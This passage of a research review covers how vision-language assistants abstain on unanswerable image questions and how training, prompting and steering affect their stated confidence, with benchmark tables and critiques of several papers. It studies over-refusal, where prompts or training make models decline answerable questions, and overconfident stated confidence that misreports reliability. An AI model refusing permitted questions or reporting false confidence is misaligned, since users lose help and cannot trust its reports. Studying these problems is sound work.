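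None of the systems would do well under the scoring rule above. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 182 picture questions right and answered 368 wrongly or without evidence, for a total of −922. The best system on the picture questions, sequential Claude with the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning, scored about −21, while an assistant that never answered would have scored 0. On the documents, the same system finished just above 0, with about 27 points from 1,526 questions. Unanswerable questions are probably rarer in ordinary use, so answering would earn more points there.

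How often an assistant declines depends on what is wrong with the evidence. The next table covers only Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning.

| Part | What the researchers changed | Unanswerable, declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Rewrote the question to need unavailable information | 78.5 |
| Pictures | Made several answers equally defensible | 45.8 |
| Pictures | Blurred, darkened or partly covered the image | 43.3 |
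| Pictures | Masked or cropped away part of the image | 26.2 |
| Documents | Removed the relevant text or page | 86.4 |
| Documents | Corrupted numbers or table columns | 71.4 |
| Documents | Asked about a period the document does not cover | 64.8 |
| Documents | Added contradictory captions or swapped units | 37.6 |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that assistants abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. This fits the document results well but the picture results less well, because masking and cropping remove evidence and yet produced the fewest abstentions. Their more detailed explanation, that assistants decline when the fault is obvious, as with a missing page or a nonsensical question, fits both sets of results. Masking part of a diagram is a less obvious fault because the image still looks like a diagram and the question about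 it still reads normally.

Before an altered item was added to the benchmark, two models from the same families as the tested assistants had to agree that it was unanswerable, or a person had to decide. Models from these families could therefore identify many of the unanswerable questions when asked to check them, but they seldom declined when simply asked to answer.

### Do the benchmarks give the answer away?

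He and Chen examined this difference in September 2026. They argue that earlier benchmarks overstate how well assistants abstain, partly because many prompts mention an "unanswerable" option, which suggests abstaining to an assistant that might not otherwise have done so. MM-UPD's results and the fog tests both show how much such an option can matter. In the fog tests, most assistants abstained once they had one. The criticism does not apply to MM-UPD's no-hint setting or to MoHoBench, which offer no such option.

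The second problem is that altered questions and images can contain shortcuts. To look for these, He and Chen gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question or only the image. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the question could be answered from the image. If the classifier succeeds, the benchmark contains clues to answerability that don't depend on comparing the question with the image.

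| Benchmark | Accuracy from the question alone (%) | Accuracy from the image alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, missing option | 99.8 | 57.4 |
| MM-UPD, options that do not fit | 98.1 | 50.0 |
| MM-UPD, question that does not fit | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| TUBench, tables with blanked cells | 50.0 | 99.7 |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| VAD-R | 48.2 | 47.6 |

The first row shows a shortcut, since nobody should be able to tell that the correct option is missing without seeing the picture. The second row is less of a problem because options that do not fit the question are a fault in the text, so detecting them from the text alone is a legitimate way to pass the test. Blanked cells in a table are easy to spot in the image whatever the question is. Results on UNK-VQA were near chance even though its images and questions are also altered, so alterations do not always leave shortcuts.

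He and Chen built their benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. They had a language model write questions about the photographs, then dropped those whose answerability a classifier could predict from the wording. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the photographs, and 926 passed. The most common reasons a question couldn't be answered were that the relevant detail was too small or was blocked from view. A person checked 100 of the test questions and found that 93 were annotated correctly.

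### Judging a question and answering it

The VAD-R test set has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. He and Chen first asked each question with no hint and recorded whether the assistant declined. They then asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, yes or no.

| Assistant | Unanswerable, declined with no hint (%) | Answerable, declined with no hint (%) | Unanswerable, judged unanswerable (%) | Answerable, judged unanswerable (%) |
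|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 2.6 | 96.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.3 | 98.7 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 9.9 |

Without a hint, none of the eleven assistants tested declined more than 23.3% of the unanswerable questions. When asked to judge whether the image could answer each question, most identified the majority of the unanswerable ones. The last column shows how much of this comes from a general tendency to say no. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught nearly every unanswerable question but also rejected 62% of the answerable ones, whereas GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 10% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.6-27B's score is high partly because that model selected the unanswerable questions.

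He and Chen also looked for the distinction inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They averaged the model's internal vectors for answerable training questions and for unanswerable ones, just before it began its reply, and used the difference as a direction d. For a new question with vector h, they computed:

answerability score = (h − c) · d / σ

Here c is the midpoint of the two averages and σ is the spread of the scores on the training questions. At one later layer, this score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. The direction came from prompts that asked the model to judge answerability, but it also worked on vectors from ordinary question answering, so the two tasks share much of the same internal signal. The model still answered 87% of the unanswerable test questions.

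The model's internal state contains usable information about answerability on VAD-R, but the evidence for a general signal is weak. He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, trained the model to choose between answering and abstaining before it wrote its reply. The model separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.93 on VAD-R, but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.58 on UNK-VQA. It may have learned more about small or hidden details in photographs than about missing evidence in general.

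On VAD-R itself, the model declined 86% of the unanswerable questions with Rep2Act, up from 13% without it. But it also wrongly declined 13% of the answerable questions, having declined none before. Its accuracy on three standard image tests hardly changed.

### Instructions, training and the reasons for refusing

An assistant can refuse a question without having detected that the image lacks the evidence to answer it. In October 2026, Suresh and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason given: insufficient evidence, safety, or no clear reason. They tested three open assistants on 900 MoHoBench questions, with no instruction and with several instructions placed before or after the question. The table shows the effect of an instruction to refuse if the image does not contain enough evidence, and the effect of supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) without any instruction. The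 last column is the highest share of the fine-tuned model's replies, with or without the instruction, that combined a refusal with an attempt to answer.

| Assistant | Refused, no instruction (%) | Instruction before the question (%) | Instruction after the question (%) | Refused after fine-tuning (%) | Mixed replies after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 87.7 | 30.8 |
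| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 90.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 94.9 | 17.7 |

Putting the instruction after the question lowered refusals in both InternVL models and raised them in Qwen. Most of the added refusals cited insufficient evidence. A vaguer instruction, to refuse requests that "should not be answered", raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate to 55.3%, but almost a third of those refusals gave no clear reason.

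Another instruction told the assistants to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, yet InternVL3-2B's refusal rate rose from 13.9% to 27.1%. Only 1.3% of its replies cited safety, so merely mentioning refusal may have made the model refuse more. The same instruction changed Qwen's refusal rate by less than 2 points, because the model started refusing 6.3% of the questions but stopped refusing another 7.9%.

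The study does not show how many answerable questions the trained models would wrongly refuse. None of them refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, and accuracy on MMMU, a test of academic questions about images, changed by at most about 2 points. But an assistant can describe almost any picture, so a description request doesn't test whether it would refuse to read a small but legible sign. The same gap exists in the evidence from Zhu and colleagues, who raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on MoHoBench from 29% to 99%.

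VAD-R does include closely matched answerable questions, and it shows more clearly that training a model to decline unanswerable questions can make it answer fewer of the answerable ones. After He and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on short replies, it answered 98% of the answerable questions but declined only 28% of the unanswerable ones. When they added written reasoning to the training replies, it declined 73% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 81% of the answerable ones. This kind of refusal training teaches a model to choose between answering and declining, but the scoring rule requires a probability that users can compare with their own threshold.

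### Steering the features behind abstention

A developer can also change a model's internal state without changing its parameters. Suresh and colleagues calculated the difference between a model's average state on questions it had refused and its average state on questions it had answered, then added a multiple of that difference to the state during generation. Refusals rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, and no model refused any of 704 requests for a description.

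Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a more selective version in November 2026. They relied on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their method has four steps:

1. They run the model on 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable variants.
2. They find the features that are most active when the model correctly abstains, and those that are most active when it answers correctly.
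3. While the model reads a new prompt, they add the directions of the top three abstention features to its internal state and subtract those of the top three answering features.
4. They scale the change by how active the abstention features already are, so that answerable questions are affected less.

If h is the internal state, v_A and v_C are the summed directions of the abstention and answering features, α is the strength and g is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, the new state is:

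h′ = h + g × α × (v_A − v_C)

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.6-7B, an older assistant. The first two columns are for UNK-VQA, where "Unanswerable" is one of four options, so random choice would score 25% on both. The next column gives accuracy on the ordinary versions of MM-UPD's missing-option questions, and the last three give paired scores for the three kinds of fault that MM-UPD tests. For the third row, Hasanov and colleagues rejected answers with a low token probability.

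| Method | Answerable (%) | Unanswerable (%) | Ordinary version (%) | Missing option, paired (%) | Options do not fit, paired (%) | Question does not fit, paired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5 | 33.2 | 81.1 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Prompt to abstain | 6.1 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Token-probability threshold | 31.1 | 44.8 | 61.6 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| Steering | 31.5 | 50.3 | 80.4 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |
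| Steering and prompt | 4.0 | 95.8 | 75.1 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 |

On UNK-VQA, steering raised correct abstention by 17 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 6. The prompt made the model decline nearly everything. On MM-UPD, however, the plain prompt had a higher paired score than steering for two of the three faults, although *Dr. No* describes steering as better on all three. Steering's advantage is that it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only about 1 point for each fault, while the prompt lowered it by 5 to 13 points.

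Steering with the chosen features had a higher paired score than the token-probability threshold on questions that did not fit the image, but a much lower one when the correct option was missing (30.2% compared with 41.3%). Fine-tuning can also work well on one fault and poorly on another. When Miyai and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-34B to decline only questions whose options did not fit, it declined 96% of new questions with that fault but only 32% of those that did not fit the image. Training on questions that did not fit the image raised the 32% figure to 96%. Developers therefore need to test abstention on each kind of unanswerable question that users are likely to ask, alongside similar questions that the image does answer.

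## Can assistants be trained or prompted to give calibrated confidence?

The easiest way to get a calibrated probability from an assistant would be to improve the prompt. In 2025, Xuan and colleagues tested a two-stage prompt that has the assistant describe the image and state its confidence in that description before answering the question. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ECE fell from 43.1 points to 36.5, so most of the error remained. Most of it also remained when Byun's team asked for three guesses, the most helpful prompt in their tests. A prompt has no fitted parameters that could work for one kind of image and fail on another, but these gains are too small to make stated confidence usable on any kind.

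### Combining token probabilities with stated confidence

An assistant's token probabilities and its stated confidence often disagree about the same answer. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, treat the disagreement as information. On multiple-choice questions, they ask for an answer and a stated confidence in every option. For the chosen option, with token probability p and stated confidence s, they compute five numbers:

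- the log-odds of p, which is log[p / (1 − p)]
- the log-odds of s
- the log-odds of an agreement score, exp(−(p − s)² / τ), where τ is a constant
- the lead of p over the next most probable option
- the entropy of the option probabilities, with its sign reversed

A logistic curve turns these numbers, x₁ to x₅, into one confidence:

combined confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ + b))]

This is Platt scaling with five inputs instead of one. The weights are fitted to labelled examples and cannot be negative, so increasing any input never lowers the confidence. A last step shifts b until average confidence equals accuracy on labelled validation questions.

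The table shows some of the results. MMStar is a set of difficult questions that can't be answered without the image. The AUROC column for single signals gives the higher of the two values.

| Assistant and test | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated | ECE, combined | AUROC, better single signal | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4 | 37.6 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
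| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU-Pro | 35.5 | 47.7 | 10.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 51.4 | 41.9 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The combination lowers ECE considerably but does little to improve the ranking of answers. For InternVL3.5-8B it clearly worsens the ranking, so a user deciding which answers to check would do better with stated confidence alone. Much of the drop in ECE may come simply from fitting to labelled answers, which ordinary Platt scaling does with one signal.

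These results provide little evidence about distribution shift, because the fitting and test questions appear to come from the same benchmarks. Dang and colleagues describe the last step as robust to shift because a shift often changes overall accuracy more than it changes which questions are hard. But the step requires an estimate of the new accuracy. If an assistant's accuracy drops from 80% to 50% on a hospital's scans, the old value of b will be too high, and finding the new one requires labelled scans.

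### Why a Brier reward favours honest confidence

Training can change the stated confidence itself. In the usual form of reinforcement training for reasoning, the assistant generates several answers to each question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence, so an assistant that always claims 100% confidence loses no reward.

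In 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed a different reward for language models, in a method called RLCR. It subtracts the squared error that the Brier score uses:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [0 − c²] = p² − (c − p)²

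The last term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. With a 70% chance, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and stating 1 earns 0.40. Giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0 doesn't help the assistant, since these earn nothing, while the highest possible average reward, p², rises with accuracy.

Squaring the distance between c and z is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, its expected value would be p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which falls as c rises whenever p is above one half. The best policy would then be to claim 100% confidence in any answer more likely right than wrong.

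The reward can only shape confidence on the questions used in training. An assistant that learns which geometry diagrams it tends to misread has learned nothing directly about foggy photos or X-rays. It may also be unable to tell its likely mistakes from its other answers, in which case the best it can do is state its overall accuracy every time. That figure would be wrong on any kind of image where its accuracy is different.

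### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

An assistant can misread a diagram and then reason correctly, or read it correctly and make a mistake in the algebra. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, argue that a single confidence hides which of these is likely. In their method, from April 2026, the assistant writes down what it sees and how it reasons, then gives each part a score from 0 to 10. Divided by 10, the visual score v and the reasoning score r are combined as a harmonic mean:

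overall confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.60. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, which suits a task where a failure in either part usually spoils the answer.

A Brier term rewards the overall confidence for matching the answer's correctness. The visual score needs a target of its own, but nobody has labelled the assistant's descriptions as right or wrong. Xiao's team estimates one from the model's token probabilities:

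1. They hide a random 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depended on the picture.
2. They compute the average entropy of the same words with the full image. Low entropy means that the model was not torn between alternatives.
3. They take the logarithm of the change minus the logarithm of the entropy as the visual certainty.
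4. They standardise this value across each training batch, squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1, and reward visual scores that come close to it.

This target is only a rough measure of whether a description is right. On 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro judged, visual certainty distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75. Standardising also centres the target near 0.5 in every batch, however good the descriptions are. Training on this target can therefore make the visual score useful for ranking descriptions, but it doesn't ensure that the score matches the probability that a description is right.

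When an answer's reward is below the average for its question, training also penalises the least visually certain words in its description up to 10% more than usual, and the most certain ones up to 10% less.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 questions from ViRL-39K, a collection of reasoning problems with diagrams, charts, tables and other pictures. They also trained a second copy of the model with RLCR on the same questions. The table gives results for seven of the thirteen tests and the mean of all thirteen.

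| Test | Accuracy, untrained (%) | Accuracy, VL-Calibration (%) | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLCR | ECE, VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL-39K, held-out questions | 62.0 | 81.6 | 62.2 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| DynaMath, generated maths problems | 48.6 | 75.3 | 42.3 | 16.5 | 8.1 |
| MathVision, competition maths | 17.1 | 48.3 | 79.4 | 20.7 | 17.0 |
| LogicVista, visual logic | 45.6 | 57.0 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 20.3 |
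| Super-CLEVR, counting objects | 92.0 | 93.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| A-OKVQA, everyday photographs | 83.6 | 87.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects | 24.9 | 45.8 | 47.4 | 34.0 | 33.5 |
| Mean of 13 tests | 51.6 | 72.7 | 42.1 | 16.7 | 9.8 |

The headline fall from 42.1 points to 9.8 relies on figures for the untrained model that look doubtful. The paper describes this model as consistently overconfident and reports an ECE of 62.2 on the held-out questions, where 38% of its answers were wrong. But overconfidence alone cannot push ECE above the share of wrong answers. Scoring unreadable confidences as zero could have produced the reported ECE.

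The comparison with RLCR is safer because higher accuracy accounts for only about a third of the gain. Calibration error was 16.7 points with RLCR and 9.8 with VL-Calibration, while accuracy was 2.3 points higher with VL-Calibration. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean error was 17.1 points with the strongest rival method and 7.1 with VL-Calibration. For an InternVL3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, it was 20.9 with RLCR and 10.3 with VL-Calibration.

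Splitting confidence into two scores did not produce this improvement by itself. With separate scores but no target for the visual one, the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE was 16.4 points, almost the same as with a single score. Adding the target lowered it to 12.1, and adding the uneven penalty on words lowered it further to 9.8.

### How unfamiliar were the test images?

Seven of the thirteen tests cover visual mathematics, which is also in the training questions, and an eighth uses held-out questions from the training collection. The low mean therefore mostly reflects performance on familiar kinds of images. Xiao's team cites MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA as evidence that the method also works out of distribution.

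The MMMU-Pro results don't support that for the 4-billion-parameter model's calibration. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy rose by 21 points and ECE fell by only 14, so the higher accuracy could explain the whole drop in ECE. VL-Calibration also did no better than RLCR on this model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its ECE was 22.0 points, compared with 35.7 for the strongest rival method, though 22 points is still a large error.

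On A-OKVQA, the paper highlights a drop in ECE from 11.2 points with RLCR to 1.7 with VL-Calibration. The untrained model's ECE was only 2.2 points, so RLCR had worsened good calibration on everyday photographs and VL-Calibration avoided doing so. This is useful to a developer who trains on mathematics and does not want to lose calibration elsewhere, but it is not evidence that the training repairs poor calibration on unfamiliar images.

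The team also made DynaMath questions unanswerable by removing the pictures. The table shows the average overall confidence of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| RLCR | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.83 | 0.22 |

VL-Calibration lowered confidence far more when the image was missing than when it was present. However, a missing image is about the most obvious fault a question can have, and assistants already decline more often when the fault is obvious. The training signal also closely matches this test, because it rewards low visual scores for descriptions that hardly depend on the image. A small or hidden detail in an otherwise clear photograph would be a harder test.

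### Training on damaged images

Developers can train an assistant on poor images so that its confidence falls when image quality is low. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues did this with semantic perturbation, which adds noise to the objects a question is about and teaches the assistant to state less confidence as the noise increases. Dang and colleagues object that the method needs several sampling passes and extra information.

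Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, built the idea into reinforcement training in May 2026. For each question, the assistant generates eight answers to the clean image and eight to a damaged copy, each with a stated confidence. The reward then includes two penalties. The ranking penalty compares every right answer with every wrong answer to the same image:

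ranking penalty = max(0, 0.05 − (confidence of right answer − confidence of wrong answer))

If the right answer has a confidence of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.78, the penalty is 0.03. The damage penalty compares an answer to the clean image with one to the damaged copy:

damage penalty = max(0, confidence on damaged − confidence on clean + m + α × severity)

Here m is the smallest drop in confidence the method requires, and α makes the required drop grow with the damage's severity, measured from 0 to 1.

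Neither penalty compares confidence with accuracy. An assistant that states 0.99 confidence for right answers and 0.94 for wrong ones fully satisfies the ranking rule, even though it is badly overconfident when wrong. The Brier reward does make this comparison, and the results below, averaged over six multiple-choice tests, are consistent with that difference. "Ordinary" means reinforcement training that rewards only right answers.

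| Assistant and training | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, severe damage (%) | ECE, clean | ECE, mild damage | ECE, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, ordinary | 43.7 | 43.6 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, both penalties | 55.2 | 53.3 | 30.3 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary | 52.7 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both penalties | 59.0 | 56.8 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
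| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 63.0 | 61.8 | 32.3 | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both penalties | 64.3 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 29.4 |

Calibration improved at every level of damage, but all three assistants still had an ECE of at least 27 points on clean images. For InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so calibration could have improved without any drop in confidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence must have fallen, by roughly 4 points on clean images.

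The training also did not reliably make confidence more sensitive to image damage. Between clean and severely damaged images, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose by 1.7 points after ordinary training and by 2.4 points after training with the penalties. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a smaller rise with the penalties than without them. The test could hardly have shown a large effect, because even severe damage lowered the assistants' accuracy by at most 3 points, whereas accuracy fell from 99% to chance in the fog experiments by Fauzan and Surya.

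The test pictures also resemble the training pictures. Cui and colleagues used the same eight kinds of damage in both, including noise, fog and JPEG compression, and two of the six test sets, M3CoT and ScienceQA, also supplied training questions, though from separate splits. The tests went beyond the training mainly in severity, which stopped at 0.6 in training and went up to 1 in testing. When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on clean images paired with damaged copies, fixing the damage at a severity of 0.6 or more led to worse calibration at every test severity than using milder damage. The team did not test whether the penalties would help with blur, which was not among the eight kinds.

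### Medical models on unseen datasets

*Separating Capability from Confidence* (September 2026) provides a much harder test of transfer. Xie, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical assistant from Google, on 4,919 questions from the radiology dataset SLAKE, then tested them on new SLAKE questions and on six medical datasets not used in training.

After ordinary reinforcement training, the models' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the run that the team examined closely, Qwen stated full confidence on 1,060 of 1,061 SLAKE test questions and MedGemma on all 1,061, although both were right on only about two thirds. At least one other MedGemma run must have settled on lower values, because the model's ECE averaged 22.9 points over three runs, whereas full confidence throughout would give about 32. But its AUROC stayed at about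 0.5 in all three, as it would if the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

The table shows averages over three runs for the trained models. "Unseen" is the average over the six other datasets.

| Model and training | ECE, SLAKE | ECE, unseen | AUROC, SLAKE | AUROC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 53.9 | 43.8 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, ordinary | 35.9 | 47.2 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
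| Qwen3-VL-2B, RLCR | 15.0 | 36.3 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, VL-Calibration | 18.3 | 30.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MedGemma, untrained | 43.0 | 37.1 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| MedGemma, ordinary | 22.9 | 28.6 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| MedGemma, RLCR | 17.2 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| MedGemma, VL-Calibration | 8.5 | 26.4 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Calibration learned on SLAKE transferred poorly to other datasets. RLCR cut MedGemma's ECE from 43.0 to 17.2 points on SLAKE, but on the unseen datasets the trained model was no better calibrated than the untrained one. VL-Calibration transferred better and had the lowest ECE on the unseen datasets for both models, but errors of 26 and 31 points are still far too large for anyone to act on the models' confidence.

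For Qwen, all three kinds of training also made confidence worse at ranking answers on the unseen datasets. Part of that decline may come from how confidence was measured, because Xie and colleagues read the untrained model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible scores, which is a finer signal than a single written number.

In the run the team examined, both models trained with RLCR ended up stating only 0% or 100% confidence. The reward should discourage this, since honest intermediate values score higher on average. But the advantage can be small, as with the 0.49 and 0.40 in the earlier example, and the models may not learn to state intermediate values from a few thousand training questions.

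Image type does not explain where the error was largest. Qwen with RLCR answered about 30% of questions correctly on both pathology images and chest X-rays, but its ECE was 21.8 points on pathology and 61.5 on X-rays, even though SLAKE is a radiology dataset. The X-ray questions were multiple-choice, while SLAKE and the pathology set ask for short answers, so the change in format may have mattered more than the change in images. MedGemma showed the reverse order, with an ECE of 42.9 points on pathology and 30.8 on X-rays. It answered 86% of the X-ray questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 14 of those 30.8 points. The rest comes from correct answers in which the model had too little confidence.

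Xie's team proposes training small classifiers on the model's internal states instead of relying on its stated confidence. Their method, DualRead, uses the states just before and after the answer, together with those for the image, and combines the results after temperature scaling. It doesn't change the answers. For Qwen, DualRead had an ECE of 3.1 points and an AUROC of 0.95 on SLAKE, much better than any stated confidence. On the unseen datasets, these worsened to 21.7 points and 0.67. Using internal states therefore lowers calibration error but doesn't solve distribution shift, because the classifiers were also trained only on SLAKE.

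Sampling held up better than DualRead on unseen data. On VQA-RAD, one of the unseen datasets, agreement among eight sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen and 0.74 for MedGemma, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 for DualRead. On SLAKE, sampling had been far behind, at 0.83 and 0.74 compared with 0.95 for DualRead on both models. This is likely because the agreement comes from the model's answers to the new question, and only the curve that converts agreement into a probability depends on the old data. Sampling requires eight extra answers per question, while DualRead needs one extra pass through the model.

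## Does a calibrated score rest on what the model saw?

An assistant can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't depend on the particular image. Suppose it answers 100 questions about bar charts, 90 of them correctly, and 100 about geometry diagrams, 60 of them correctly. If it states 90% for every chart and 60% for every diagram, its ECE is 0. Its error-detection AUROC is 0.70, because most of its mistakes are on the diagrams. Yet its confidence depends only on the kind of question, so it would state 90% even for a chart it had misread.

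Such a score could fail when the images change. If a user photographs the charts in poor light and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, the assistant will still state 90%, and its calibration error on charts will be 40 points. An assistant that detected bars it couldn't read could lower its confidence on those charts. This is an inference from how such a score works, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

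### Changing or hiding what the assistant wrote

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026), Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the image description, reasoning and answer it has just written. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration-4B, a version that Xiao and colleagues trained to rate its perception and its reasoning separately.

On four tests of visual mathematics, they replaced one part of the text at a time and kept the rest. They recorded the probability of every confidence score from 0 to 10 and compared the results for two alternative versions of the same part, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

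divergence = ½ Σ P(c) log₂[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c) / M(c)]

P(c) and Q(c) are the probabilities of score c with the two versions, and M(c) is their average. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows how often the divergence was 0.1 or less, which the team counts as hardly any change. The ranges cover the four tests.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B, hardly changed (%) | VL-Calibration-4B, hardly changed (%) |
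|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40 | 82–90 |
| Reasoning | 18–23 | 34–48 |
| Answer | 58–72 | 78–89 |

The results for the description look worse than they are. The team asked another model for descriptions that were worded differently but still true to the image and led to the same answer, so there was little reason for confidence to change. The results for the answer are more worrying, because a different answer to the same question should usually get a different confidence.

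The team's measure of change may also exaggerate the effect of training. VL-Calibration gives two scores, and the measure averages the divergence over both. If a new description changed the visual score by 0.18 but did not change the reasoning score, the average of 0.09 would count as hardly any change. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the figures for the description were 64–73% before training and 70–79% after, a much smaller difference.

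Divergence also ignores how far apart the scores are. Moving all the probability from a score of 9 to a score of 10 gives the maximum divergence of 1. Moving from an even split between 5 and 9 to a split of 20% and 80% raises average confidence by 12 points but gives a divergence of only 0.07.

In another experiment, the assistants wrote a description and reasoning, and Yang and colleagues then hid part of that text while the assistants produced their confidence. Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share rose to 75%, but went up again when the team hid everything. The team concludes that the assistants hardly use what they wrote. Confidence may have dipped only because text with gaps looks garbled.

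However, the image stayed visible throughout, so a model could ignore its description and judge the answer against the image. VL-Calibration-4B's confidence does depend on whether an image is present, since it fell sharply when Xiao and colleagues removed the image. The masking result is still a problem for VL-Calibration's design, in which the model is supposed to rate the description it has just written.

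Models also express doubt as they reason. About 22% of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses and 57% of VL-Calibration-4B's contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck". The team measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed, keeping the final answer the same. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained one. The trained model's confidence moved more often, but neither model's confidence fell systematically. Confidence should fall only if such phrases tend to come before mistakes, and a model may also write "wait" before a routine check.

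### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

The team used these experiments to develop the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), which has two forms. The trajectory is the text that leads up to the confidence.

TGS-self = average of (confidence with the assistant's own reasoning visible − confidence with it hidden)

TGS-pair = average of (confidence with a correct version − confidence with a flawed version)

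Confidence here is the probability-weighted average of the scores from 0 to 10, divided by 10. A positive result means that confidence changes with the text in the expected direction, and a result near zero means that it hardly changes.

TGS-pair needs texts with known faults. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was given the right answer to each question and wrote a correct description and line of reasoning. A smaller model then changed one detail of the description, such as a count or a colour, or inserted one mistake into the reasoning. A simple rule altered the answer. Each flawed version differs from the correct one in only one of these three parts. The benchmark, TGS-Bench, covers 18,295 questions from ten existing tests, mostly of visual mathematics. The table gives averages over those tests, with ECE and both forms of TGS in percentage points.

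| Model | ECE | Error-detection AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.2 | 0.54 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 11.6 | 0.76 | −1.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2 | 0.56 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 8.1 | 0.77 | −1.8 | 6.5 |

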